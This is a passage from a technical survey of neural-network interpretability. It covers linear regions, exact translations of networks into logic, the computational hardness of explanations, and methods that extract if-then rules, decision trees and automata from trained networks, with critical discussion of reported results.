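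*A simple geometric proof for the benefit of depth in ReLU networks* (2021) gives a simpler but looser limit for two inputs. A network with d layers of w units has at most w^(2d) regions. Arranging 100 units in ten layers of ten instead of a single layer raises the limit from 5,051 to 10²⁰. A real network may have far fewer regions, but according to *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), earlier work showed that deep networks can have exponentially more regions than shallow ones with the same number of parameters.

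Typical deep networks have fewer regions than these limits allow. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves an upper limit, independent of depth, on the average number of regions in a randomly initialised network. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (2018) obtains tighter limits for trained networks by accounting for units that never switch.

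In networks with one hidden layer, however, almost any choice of weights gives exactly the number of regions in the table, so a typical network with 100 units and ten inputs has about 19 trillion.

### Rule lists with perfect fidelity

When every input has a limited number of possible values, an exact translation can use ordinary if-then rules. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) translates networks this way. Numerical inputs such as age must first be divided into ranges.

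Lal and Mithal explain NN2Rules with a network that decides whether a tomato is ripe from its colour (red or yellow) and size (small, medium or big). For each hidden unit, NN2Rules lists the combinations of input values that turn the unit on, along with the weighted sum the unit then outputs. In this network, both hidden units output 1 for a red tomato that is medium or big, and 0 for any other. The output unit adds the two values, subtracts 1 and classifies the tomato as ripe if the result is not negative. This gives two rules for ripeness, "red and medium" and "red and big". In a larger network, NN2Rules combines the lists from one layer to build those of the next.

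The rules always give the same answer as the network because they come from its arithmetic. Lal and Mithal tested the method on four datasets, using networks with only nine hidden units.

| Dataset | Possible inputs | Different positive examples in the training data | Rules for a positive answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 108,864 | 1,793 | 12,802 |
| Use of contraception | 18,432 | 344 | 2,064 |
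| Nursery admission | 12,960 | 6,663 | 280 |
| Acceptable cars | 1,728 | 414 | 182 |

The list for income has seven times as many rules as there were distinct positive training examples. A shorter list could record those examples, although it would not apply to other people. The lists for the nursery and car networks have fewer rules than positive examples, so those networks captured some regularity in the data.

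Part of the length comes from the method. NN2Rules processes the inputs in a fixed order, and a rule that includes one input must also specify all the earlier ones. This makes the lists quicker to combine, but it can split one general rule into many narrow ones. The true minimum for the income network may therefore be well below 12,802.

The obvious way to shrink the result is to keep only the rules that apply to at least one training example. This reduces fidelity only slightly overall, but can reduce it severely on the test cases the network gets wrong.

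| Dataset | Rules kept | Fidelity on all test cases | Fidelity on the network's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 553 | 99.2% | 98.2% |
| Use of contraception | 134 | 95.9% | 93.3% |
| Nursery admission | 242 | 98.5% | 53.1% |
| Acceptable cars | 163 | 94.5% | 53.8% |

For nursery admissions, removing 38 of the 280 rules left a list that reproduced only about half of the network's errors. An auditor who wants to understand those errors needs the rules that applied to no training example.

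### Logics for continuous values and for text

Ordinary logic has only two truth values, so an exact translation of a network with continuous inputs has to include numerical conditions. Łukasiewicz logic allows any truth value from 0 to 1, so its formulas can express some of the network's arithmetic directly. For example, the value of "not A" is 1 minus the value of A, and one form of "or" adds two values and caps the result at 1. Preto and Finger (2026), in *Neural Networks into Łukasiewicz Logic, with Applications to Formal Verification*, describe an exact translation for ReLU networks whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. Their method first lists the linear regions, so the work can still grow exponentially with the number of units. They hope to replace this step with a direct translation that takes polynomial time.

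Transformers need a logic that can describe texts of any length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, use first-order logic with variables that stand for positions in the text. For example, a(i) is true if position i holds the letter a. The logic has the usual quantifiers, "for every position" (∀) and "for some position" (∃), and adds a majority quantifier, M, which means "for at least half of all positions". This sentence describes a block of a's followed by an equally long block of b's:

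Mi. a(i) ∧ Mj. b(j) ∧ ¬∃k,ℓ. (a(k) ∧ b(ℓ) ∧ ℓ < k)

In words, at least half the positions hold an a, at least half hold a b, and no b comes before an a. The first two conditions together imply that there are equally many of each. The sentence is true of aaaabbbb but false of aaabbbbb, which has too few a's, and of baaaabbb, which has a b before an a.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that for every log-precision transformer that gives a yes-or-no answer, there is a single sentence in this logic that gives the same answers on texts of every length. "Log-precision" means that the number of binary digits in each stored number grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length.

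The number of digits must grow with the length of the text because an attention head may spread its attention evenly over all n tokens. Each token then receives a weight of 1/n, which rounds to zero for large enough n if the number of digits is fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal estimate that the usual 16-bit format is sufficient for about 2²⁶ tokens, or 67 million.

*Tighter Bounds on the Expressivity of Transformer Encoders* (Chiang, Cholak and Pillay, 2023) had already proved a similar result for fixed-precision transformers. Its logic can count positions but not compare their order, so it cannot express the example with a's and b's.

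A logical sentence that describes a real transformer would be unreadable. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof replaces each part of the transformer with a circuit of threshold gates, which does the arithmetic one binary digit at a time, and then uses a known equivalence between such circuits and majority logic. The resulting sentence describes the wiring of binary arithmetic, and its parts need not correspond to words, topics or rules of grammar.

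Chiang and colleagues' construction gives an idea of the size. It defines an arithmetic operation by listing the result for every possible input. Two 16-bit numbers have 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible combinations, so a single multiplication could take billions of cases. In the worst case, the whole sentence grows in proportion to

L × H × d² × F

where L is the number of layers, H the number of attention heads per layer, d the length of the list of numbers at each position, and F the size of the largest arithmetic definition. With 12 layers, 12 heads and lists of 768 numbers, the product of the first three terms is already about 85 million. This estimate also assumes that the sentence writes out each repeated part only once. Decompiling a transformer into a program can lead to a similar problem, with a first draft of exponential length.

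An exact equivalence can also explain very little. The theorem implies that a transformer's answer to any given input equals one binary digit of the result of a single integer division, where the transformer and the input determine the two numbers. Knowing which numbers to divide would not explain how a model recognises spam.

Merrill and Sabharwal nevertheless propose majority logic as a target language for extracted programs, because each part of a sentence in this logic states a condition on the input. They leave the translation of real transformers to future work. Their proof covers only a single pass through the model, so it does not extend to language models reasoning step by step, which write text and then read it back.

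### Why a short equivalent can be hard to find

A long translation may have a much shorter equivalent. For example, suppose a network has 50 inputs and, for each input x, two hidden units that compute ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). Subtracting the second from the first always gives x, so the network may compute just one weighted sum of its inputs, even though it has 2⁵⁰ regions, about a quadrillion. Someone with only the list of regions would have to discover that they all share the same formula.

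Complexity theory studies how the time needed for such tasks grows with the size of the problem. A method is considered fast if its time grows at most polynomially. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a fast method can solve, and NP contains those for which a fast method can check a proposed solution. A problem in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would yield fast methods for everything in NP. Most researchers believe that no fast method exists for any NP-complete problem, which is equivalent to P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

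Questions about networks are hard in this sense because a ReLU unit can act as a logic gate. For inputs of 0 and 1, ReLU(1 − x) is "not x" and ReLU(x + y − 1) is "x and y". A network can therefore compute any logical formula, and deciding whether its output can ever be 1 means deciding whether the formula can be true, which is the best-known NP-complete problem.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) analyzes how hard it is to compute the answers to four questions about a model's individual decisions. Suppose a model approves or refuses a loan based on true-or-false facts about the applicant.

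| Question | Decision tree | One threshold unit | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could changing at most k facts reverse the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular facts guarantee the decision, whatever the others are? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k facts that guarantees the decision? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If some facts are missing, how many ways of filling them in lead to approval? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

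The coNP-complete question resembles Wurm's problem of checking whether an extracted rule holds, where a "no" answer is easy to confirm but a "yes" answer is not. The third question is probably harder for networks, because it requires searching through sets of facts and doing a check of this kind for each set. Complexity theorists consider the hardest problems in #P, a class of counting problems, harder still.

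These results imply that, unless P equals NP, no fast method can translate every ReLU network into an equivalent decision tree that tests one fact at a time. If one existed, we could answer the first question quickly for any network by translating it and then using the fast method for trees, so P would equal NP. Even a tree does not make every question easy, since the third row shows that finding the shortest sufficient reason for a tree's decision is NP-complete.

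Shortening a rule list is itself computationally hard. Extracted rules usually take the form of an OR of ANDs. Christopher Umans, whose work Barceló and colleagues draw on, proved that deciding whether such a formula has an equivalent below a given length is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

### Approximate reasons and small circuits

The problem remains difficult even when certainty is not required. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) looked for small sets of inputs that determine the answer with probability at least δ. They keep these inputs fixed and set the others at random.

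For example, the formula "(A and B) or not C" is true when A, B and C are all true. If A and B stay fixed, it remains true whatever the value of C. If only A stays fixed, it remains true with probability 3/4. Fixing one input is therefore enough for δ = 0.7, but δ = 0.9 requires fixing two.

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that, for δ of at least one half and below 1, deciding whether any set of at most k inputs is enough is complete for the class NP^PP. The two parts of the name correspond to two difficulties, choosing the set (NP) and calculating the probability (PP). Random sampling can largely overcome the second if we accept a small error in the probability.

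Finding a small set remains hard even then. Unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest possible size, where d is the number of inputs and α is any fixed positive number. With 1,000 inputs and α = 0.1, this factor is about 500, while returning all the inputs guarantees a factor of 1,000. Wäldchen and colleagues stated these results for logic circuits, which ReLU networks can imitate.

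Interpretability researchers often search for a small set of a network's units and connections that accounts for some behaviour, instead of a small set of inputs. They also call such a set a circuit. A typical problem is to decide whether there is a circuit of at most a given size that produces the same output as the full network.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analysed many versions of this problem for multilayer networks. Many have no fast method under standard assumptions, and several kinds of approximation do not help. Some remain hard even when certain features of the network or circuit are small. They also found less ambitious versions that a fast method can solve.

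### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Many hardness results in computer science relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula made of clauses with three conditions each can be true. An OpenAI system refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic (2026) published a separate refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, based on an algorithm that an internal Claude model found without human input.

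Barceló and colleagues and Wäldchen and colleagues proved, without this hypothesis or any other unproven assumption, that their problems are complete for the classes named above. Concluding that no fast method exists requires P ≠ NP or a similar assumption. The new algorithms for 3-SAT take less than exponential time but more than polynomial time, so the question of P and NP is still open and the NP-hardness results stand.

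Two finer results use other assumptions. Barceló and colleagues showed that the first question in their table is harder for a certain kind of network with 36 layers than for one with 6, provided that a particular hierarchy of complexity classes does not collapse. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not settle whether that hierarchy collapses. Adolfi and colleagues' results about small features assume that FPT ≠ W[1]. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have implied this, so its refutation removes one reason to believe the assumption, which may still be true.

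Faster algorithms for 3-SAT could also speed up some searches for explanations. The speedup depends on how much a question about a network grows when translated into a 3-SAT problem.

### Worst cases and trained networks

These hardness results all concern the worst case. They rule out a fast method that works on every network, and their proofs use networks built specially to encode difficult formulas. Training may seldom produce similar networks. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest looking for the properties that determine how hard a model is to interpret in practice. Chip design offers some encouragement, since engineers routinely use solvers on its large logical formulas even though the general problem is NP-complete.

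A method can also exploit known structure in a particular network. The fast network-to-tree algorithm in *Towards a theory of model distillation* depends on such structure. Other methods, such as those in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), search for circuits with provable guarantees. Trained networks may be easier than the worst case, but researchers have to test this on actual networks.

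*Less Is Harder Than More* (Simas, 2026) gives an example of how much a model's structure can help. Checking whether one input is unnecessary is coNP-complete for a model given as a logic circuit, but Simas carried out such checks on a decision-tree classifier of handwritten digits. The classifier divides each image into 16 blocks with four possible values each, giving about 4.3 billion possible images.

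Each leaf of the tree covers a range of values for every block and gives one answer. To test whether the classifier needs a block, Simas compares pairs of leaves with different answers. If their ranges overlap on all the other blocks, two images exist that differ only in that block but receive different answers, so the classifier needs it. The comparison covers every possible image without examining each one.

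In an ordinary test on 510 held-out images, eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all the classifier's answers, but reproducing them across all possible images required fifteen.

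## Extracting if-then rules from trained classifiers

Because exact translations are usually too long to read, most extraction methods accept some errors to get a shorter set of rules. These methods have worked fairly well on small networks and on the last layer of some deeper ones, but have often failed on the earlier layers.

### Subset search

The simplest method takes one unit at a time and treats each input as on or off. It lists the combinations of inputs that push the unit's sum over its threshold whatever the remaining inputs are.

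Suppose unit A has a threshold of 1.5, inputs B, C and D with weights of 1, and an input E with a weight of −1. No single input is enough. B and C add up to 2, but E can reduce this to 1, so the pair is enough only when E is off. The full search gives four rules for turning A on:

- B and C and not E
- B and D and not E
- C and D and not E
- B and C and D

It also finds "B and C and D and not E", but drops this rule because the last one already covers it.

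Units with many inputs have too many input combinations to list, so practical versions of rule extraction limit the search. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a 1988 method that allowed at most four conditions per rule. It still produced more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

### M-of-N rules

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the rules produced by subset search often obscure a simple pattern. The four rules above are equivalent to "at least 3 of (B, C, D, not E)". Their algorithm looks for such M-of-N rules directly, by treating inputs with similar weights as interchangeable.

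Take a unit with a threshold of 11 and seven inputs, three with weights near 6.1 and four with weights near 1.1. The algorithm has six steps:

1. Group inputs with similar weights. Here this gives a strong group of three and a weak group of four.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Remove groups that make no difference. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, which is too little, while two strong inputs alone give 12.2, which is enough. The weak group can therefore never change the result.
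4. Retrain the thresholds with the weights fixed, because the earlier steps may have changed when units switch on.
5. Write each unit as a rule about a weighted sum of its remaining inputs.
6. Remove the weights where possible. In this case the rule becomes "at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs".

Sometimes more than one group remains. For example, a unit might switch on when 5.1 times the number of true inputs among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. The algorithm turns this into three rules, which switch the unit on if two inputs in the first group are true, if one in the first and two in the second are true, or if all three in the second are true. If a unit would need more than five such rules, the algorithm keeps the weighted sum.

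A single M-of-N rule, such as "at least 5 of these 10 conditions are true", can replace 252 rules that each join five conditions with AND. Extracting M-of-N rules is also faster than subset search, because the running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs per unit rather than exponentially.

### Early tests on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on networks they had built from textbook rules about DNA and then trained on examples. The hidden units therefore had names from the start, such as "minus 35" for a binding site about 35 positions before a gene. The extracted rules could use these names as long as training did not change what the units represented, and Towell and Shavlik's inspection suggested that it usually did not.

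The two tasks were recognising promoters and finding splice junctions, the points where cells cut out superfluous DNA when making proteins. The table gives fidelity on the training examples.

| | Promoters | Splice junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Rules from subset search | 322 | 364 |
| Fidelity of subset search | 87% | 86% |
| Fidelity of M-of-N rules | 99% | 93% |
| Fidelity of M-of-N rules where the network is wrong | 10% | 31% |

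The M-of-N method described the promoter network, which had about 3,000 connections, in only nine rules. Towell and Shavlik called the rules "somewhat murky", and some were hard to follow because they compared weighted counts of matching DNA letters with a threshold.

On new promoter sequences, the M-of-N rules were about as accurate as the network and significantly more accurate than rules from C4.5, a standard program that learns decision trees directly from data. On splice junctions, C4.5 was as accurate as both the network and the rules extracted from it.

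The last row of the table shows that the rules reproduced few of the network's mistakes. Towell and Shavlik explain that extraction removes many weak connections, which often fit chance patterns in the training data. In tests on two of the MONK's problems, the extracted rules needed fewer training examples than the network to classify all 432 possible cases correctly. This was true for all but one of the variants that the network could learn.

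### TREPAN

M-of-N extraction needs access to the weights and works best when hidden units already have names. TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced a few years later, works without access to the weights or named hidden units. It grows a decision tree by querying the network, and each test in the tree can be an M-of-N rule.

TREPAN starts with a single leaf and repeatedly replaces one leaf with a question. It chooses the leaf with the highest value of

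(share of inputs that reach the leaf) × (1 − fidelity at the leaf)

A leaf that receives 40% of inputs with 90% fidelity scores 0.04, so it comes before a leaf that receives 5% with 50% fidelity, which scores 0.025.

TREPAN chooses each question using at least 1,000 examples that reach the leaf. If the training data contains too few, it generates new ones that would reach the same leaf, and the network labels them. It first finds the best question with a single condition, then tries to improve it by adding conditions. It stops splitting a leaf when almost all the leaf's examples belong to one class. In the experiments, the tree also stopped growing at 15 questions.

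The algorithm draws each feature of a generated example separately from that feature's distribution in the training data. The examples can therefore combine values that never occur together in reality, so some of the tree may describe the network's behaviour on impossible inputs.

| Task | Network accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Questions in TREPAN tree | Questions in C4.5 tree |
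|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 71.0% | 94.1% | 11.8 | 17.5 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 84.4% | 85.7% | 9.2 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 90.3% | 92.4% | 10.0 | 155.0 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 89.2% | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.1 |

In all four tasks, the tree TREPAN extracted was more accurate than the tree C4.5 learned directly, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. The extracted tree recovered about 80% of the network's accuracy advantage over C4.5 for heart disease, but only 29% for protein-coding DNA. TREPAN's questions are longer than C4.5's, so comparing the number of questions overstates how much smaller its trees are. For protein-coding DNA, TREPAN's tree had 36 individual conditions and C4.5's had 155, but for heart disease TREPAN's had 20.8 and C4.5's had 17.5.

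These results are good evidence that a network can help produce a better small tree. But the networks had at most one hidden layer of 40 units, and TREPAN reveals nothing about what those units do.

### Searching for rules in every layer

A deep network's hidden units have no ready-made names, and each layer depends on the one before. Odense and d'Avila Garcez (2020), in *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested whether short M-of-N rules can describe such units at all. For each unit, they looked for the rule with the lowest value of

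L = E + βC

E is the error, the share of test inputs on which the rule and the unit disagree. C is the rule's complexity, and β is the weight given to complexity. With β = 0, the search returns the most accurate rule regardless of length, and higher values favour shorter rules.

C depends on the number of conditions in the rule when it is written out as an OR of ANDs, which is M times the number of ways to choose M conditions from N. C is the logarithm of this number divided by the largest value the logarithm can take for a unit with that many inputs, so it lies between 0 and 1.

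The units have continuous values, so the method first gives each one a threshold that turns it into a true-or-false condition. It then ranks a unit's inputs by the size of their weights. For the top input, the top two, the top three and so on, it tests every rule of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". With 100 inputs, this means testing about 5,000 rules, far fewer than if it tried every subset of inputs.

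A first-layer unit in a network that recognises clothing illustrates the trade-off. The unit's input is a patch of 5 × 5 pixels.

| Best rule as β rises | Conditions when written out | Error |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 of 13 | 6,435 | 2.5% |
| At least 3 of 4 | 12 | 4.3% |
| One condition | 1 | 13% |

Odense and d'Avila Garcez print these errors as 0.025%, 0.043% and 0.13%, but the accuracies they list elsewhere indicate that the figures are fractions.

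### Where the rules failed

The main experiment used three networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, then a layer of 128 units and an output layer. The first convolutional layer had 16 filters and the second had 8. One network used ReLU in its convolutional layers and another used tanh, a smooth function that levels off at −1 and 1. In the third, the first three layers were trained as part of an autoencoder, a network trained to reconstruct its input, and only the output layer was trained to classify digits.

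Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested the rules on 5,000 images. They gave each rule the network's own values for its inputs, so mistakes in one layer could not affect the next. Even so, they found acceptably short and accurate rules only for the output layers of the ReLU and tanh networks, where the average error was about 1.3% at a complexity of 0.087.

The layer of 128 units was the hardest to describe with rules in both the ReLU and tanh networks. Odense and d'Avila Garcez suggest that many of its inputs individually have too little effect to appear in a rule but have a large effect together. This resembles Hinton's view that networks combine many weak regularities. The two networks had similar minimum errors in each layer, but rules for the tanh network could be much shorter with little loss of accuracy.

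The autoencoder reversed part of the pattern. Its 128-unit layer was easier to describe than those of the other networks, but no rule, however complex, was accurate for its output layer. How a network learns can therefore determine which of its layers have short rules. The result for the output layer contradicts the paper's abstract, which describes the output layers of autoencoders as highly explainable.

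In the second layer, the autoencoder's rules had an error of 6.1% at a complexity of 0.144, and the tanh network's had an error of 6.6% at 0.18. Each unit in this layer has 144 inputs, from a 3 × 3 patch in each of 16 filters. With that many inputs, a complexity of 0.144 corresponds roughly to the rule "at least 10 of these 20", which would take about 1.8 million conditions to write without M-of-N notation.

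Errors of 6% can also add up across filters. If the rules for each of eight filters fail independently on 6% of images, at least one filter's rules will fail on 39% of images, giving the next layer's rules a wrong input.

### How far the negative result reaches

The failure does not seem to be due mainly to a poor search. On small networks, Odense and d'Avila Garcez compared their method with CORELS, a program that finds provably optimal rule lists within set limits. At similar complexity, the CORELS rules were only about one to three percentage points more accurate. CORELS ran out of memory on a network with 25 hidden units, so they could not extend the comparison to the deep networks.

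The result also applies only to M-of-N rules, which give every condition the same importance, and the method allows each unit only one threshold per rule. Rules with weighted conditions could match the units more closely. A network may also spread a feature across many units (superposition), and then even a perfect rule for one unit would describe only part of the feature. Odense and d'Avila Garcez therefore have good evidence against short M-of-N rules for single hidden units, but their suggestion that rule extraction may be impossible as a general method goes beyond what their experiments show.

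Their positive result for output layers held on two more image sets. The table shows how often the rules agreed with the network's output units.

| Images | Agreement with β = 0 (complexity) | Agreement with β = 0.1 (complexity) |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% (0.03) | 99.9% (0.024) |
| Handwritten digits | 99.6% (0.70) | 98.7% (0.06) |
| Clothing | 99.3% (0.28) | 98.8% (0.06) |

For digits, a complexity of 0.06 corresponds roughly to "at least 4 of these 8 units". However, each rule covers only one class, so with ten equally common digits, a rule that always outputs "not a 7" already agrees with the network about 90% of the time.

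Agreement on ordinary images is also weak evidence of agreement on unusual ones. Odense and d'Avila Garcez slightly altered 1,000 digit images so that the network misclassified all of them. When they replaced the output layer with the most complex rules, 376 of the answers were correct. The rules therefore disagreed with the network on at least 376 images, so their fidelity was at most 62.4%. The rules' resistance to the attack may be useful, but it also shows that they do not describe how the network responds to it.

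### Rules over hidden predicates

A more recent method, *NEUROLOGIC*, on the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, builds rules from the units of one chosen layer rather than tracing rules back through every layer. It takes advantage of later layers often being easier to describe.

For each unit and class, the method looks for the threshold t with the highest purity:

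purity(t) = share of the class's inputs with a value of at least t + share of other inputs with a value below t

A perfect unit scores 2 and a useless one about 1. The best units for each class become hidden predicates, which are conditions such as "unit 212 is at least 0.7". Each training example of the class gives a pattern of true and false predicates. Joining all these patterns with OR produces a very long rule, which a decision tree learner shortens.

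On small networks, the final step is to express each predicate in terms of the inputs, again with a decision tree. The table compares the results with those of C5.0, a successor to C4.5 that the experimenters applied to the whole network without using its hidden units.

| Task | C5.0 accuracy | *NEUROLOGIC* accuracy | *NEUROLOGIC* fidelity | *NEUROLOGIC* clauses | Accuracy of always choosing the commoner class |
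|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR with eight irrelevant inputs | 52.6% | 89.6% | 90.3% | 10.8 | about 50% |
| Hormone receptors in breast cancer | 92.7% | 92.8% | 92.7% | 5.8 | about 76% |
| Type of breast tumour | 87.9% | 90.7% | 92.0% | 3.6 | 91.3% |
| Gamma rays | 82.8% | 84.6% | 90.8% | 6.0 | about 65% |

The last column follows from the class sizes that *NEUROLOGIC* lists. For tumour type, a single rule that always gives the more common diagnosis would be more accurate than the extracted rules. The XOR task has an exact solution with two clauses, but the method produced about eleven and still misclassified a tenth of cases. For hormone receptors, looking inside the network barely improved accuracy over C5.0 but cut the number of clauses from about 22 to 6.

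The method also works on a transformer. The test used DistilBERT, a language model with six layers and about 66 million parameters, already trained to label tweets as angry, joyful, optimistic or sad. Rules built from the first layer labeled 38.92% of tweets correctly. Accuracy rose with each layer and reached 80.58% at the sixth, compared with 80.59% for the network itself.

The rules for the sixth layer consist of 114 clauses with about five conditions each. But they replace only the last step of the computation, so the transformer still has to calculate the units' values. Almost equal accuracy also doesn't guarantee that the rules closely match the transformer's predictions.

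### The predicate problem

People can understand a rule only if they know what its terms mean. "If unit 212 is at least 0.7 and unit 45 is at least 0.3, the tweet is sad" is short and exact, but it explains nothing to someone who does not know what the two units respond to. Towell and Shavlik avoided this problem by starting with named units. For an ordinary network, researchers have to ground the predicates by connecting them to something in the input that people can recognise.

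To ground the tweet rules, the experimenters hid individual words and checked whether a rule that had been true became false. They recorded each word together with a simple pattern, such as its position in the sentence. In the first layer, the main rule for sadness depended mostly on common words such as "the" and "of". In the sixth, it depended on words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression".

These words are easy to understand but capture much less than the unit-based rules. The grounded version had an F1 score of 0.499 at detecting sad tweets. F1 balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1. A detector that finds half of the sad tweets but is wrong in half of its alarms would score 0.5. An existing dictionary of emotional words scored 0.297, so the network did help to find better words. The accuracy of 80.58% is a different measure and applies to the unit-based rules,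 not to the words.

*LOGICXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules. Earlier methods build rules from abstract concepts, usually measure the rules' fidelity, and then show the user one fragment of a molecule for each concept. Geng and colleagues instead measure fidelity on the fragments and give each class equal weight.

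By this measure, an earlier method called GraphTrail scored 50% at predicting which molecules pass from the blood into the brain. None of the fragments in its rules was chemically valid, so no real molecule could match them. The rules therefore gave every molecule the same default answer, which was right for one class and wrong for the other.

*LOGICXGNN* addresses this problem by tying each predicate to a pattern that occurs in the data. A predicate combines the shape of an atom's neighbourhood with a record of whether certain network values there exceed their thresholds. Decision trees then find which kinds of atoms make the predicate true. On the same task, this method raised fidelity to 85.3%, and every fragment was valid.

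The method also recovered a known rule. In an artificial dataset, a graph belongs to the positive class if it contains at least two of a house, a wheel and a grid. The extracted rules expressed all three pairs once the decision tree had a depth of 10. Results on real data were less consistent, and fidelity was only 59.7% on a large set of Twitch social networks.

### Four rules for breast cancer

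The predicate problem does not arise if every condition refers to an input that already has a meaning. In the 2026 workshop paper *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie train a network on medical data, fit a decision tree to its predictions and turn each path through the tree into a rule. The conditions in these rules refer to measurements such as the area of cell nuclei or a patient's body mass index.

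One way to shorten the list of extracted rules is to remove one, two or three rules at a time and measure the change in accuracy. Another is to use Shapley values, which estimate a rule's contribution by averaging its effect over all possible combinations of the other rules.

| Model | Breast cancer accuracy (rules) | Diabetes accuracy (rules) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 94% | 77% |
| All extracted rules | 89% (14) | 72% (31) |
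| Three harmful rules removed | 92% (11) | 73% (28) |
| Rules with the largest Shapley values | 92% (4) | 73% (8) |

Choosing rules by the importance of their measurements worked less well, especially for diabetes, where eleven rules reached only 66%. With the Shapley selection, the rules scored two percentage points below the network for breast cancer and four below it for diabetes. Some doctors might accept this loss for a list that fits on one page.

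The breast cancer figures are less certain than they look. The dataset has 569 cases, and the accuracies after each removal are consistent with a test set of about 171, or 30% of them. If so, the three "harmful" rules caused only about six errors in total, and Alsowail and colleagues chose which rules to remove using the same cases on which they report the final accuracy. Choosing rules this way tends to make accuracy look higher than it would be for new patients.

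Only the step from the tree to the rules is exact, though Alsowail and colleagues describe the whole translation from network to rules that way. The tree approximates the network, and they define fidelity but report no value for it. A hospital that used the rules in place of the network would not need high fidelity, but it would need to know whether the network had improved the rules. Alsowail and colleagues give no result for a decision tree trained directly on the patients' data, which might have done just as well.

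## Extracting automata and programs from sequence models

If-then rules suit classifiers whose inputs have a fixed size. A network that reads sequences may have to handle inputs of any length, and no finite list of conditions on particular positions can cover them all. An automaton or a program can, because it repeats the same steps.

### Automata from recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time and uses each symbol to update its hidden state, a list of numbers. A finite automaton also updates its state with each symbol, but it has only finitely many states, while a hidden state can take countless values. Anyone extracting an automaton therefore has to decide which hidden states to treat as the same.

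In 1996 Christian Omlin and Lee Giles divided the range of each hidden number into equal intervals. This cut the space of hidden states into boxes, and they made each box one state of the automaton. Their method starts in the box that contains the initial hidden state, tries every symbol, notes which box the network moves to, and does the same from each new box. They demonstrated it on networks with eight hidden numbers, where two intervals per number give 256 boxes. With 50 hidden numbers there are 2⁵⁰ boxes, about a quadrillion. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav tried the method on networks of this size and larger in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017). It did not produce a complete automaton within 1,000 seconds, and the partial ones often had more than 60,000 states. Other methods group similar hidden states into clusters, but the user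 has to choose the number of clusters in advance, and too few will merge states that behave differently.

Weiss and colleagues instead learn the automaton by asking questions, using L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* needs a teacher who can say whether a given string belongs to the language and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher must also supply a string that shows the error. Running the trained network on a string answers the first kind of question. The second kind is much harder to answer because there are infinitely many strings to check.

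Weiss and colleagues answer equivalence queries approximately by building a second, cruder automaton from the network's hidden states and comparing it with the L\* automaton. Suppose the crude automaton sends two strings to the same state, but the L\* automaton sends them to different states. Then some ending, added to both strings, makes the L\* automaton classify them differently while the crude one classifies them the same. They run both extended strings through the network. If the network disagrees with the L\* automaton on either string, that string is a counterexample for L\*. If it agrees on both, the crude automaton has merged two states that it needs to split.

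This worked well for networks that had learned simple languages. With a 30-second limit, the method recovered exactly the intended language in 36 of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages. But agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either one matches the network. In one experiment, the method ended with a two-state automaton that described the network badly.

The method struggled with networks that had learned something more complicated than intended. One network recognised simple email addresses with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Within seconds, the method found that the network also wrongly accepted "25.net" and "5x.nem". But the method could not find a good automaton in 400 seconds, and one 134-state automaton it proposed was hardly better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small automaton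 describes this network. Whenever a network in their experiments had failed to generalise properly, the method soon found several misclassified strings, the automaton grew large and the search ran out of time.

### From hidden states to Python

Automata are a clumsy way to express arithmetic. An automaton that keeps a running total needs a separate state for every possible total, whereas a program needs only one variable. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, introduced MIPS, which turns a recurrent network's hidden state into a few such variables and writes the result in Python. It is the automatic method behind Tegmark's example of a network that learned to add. It has five steps:

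1. Train recurrent networks of many sizes and keep the simplest one that makes no errors on test data.
2. Simplify its weights without changing its answers.
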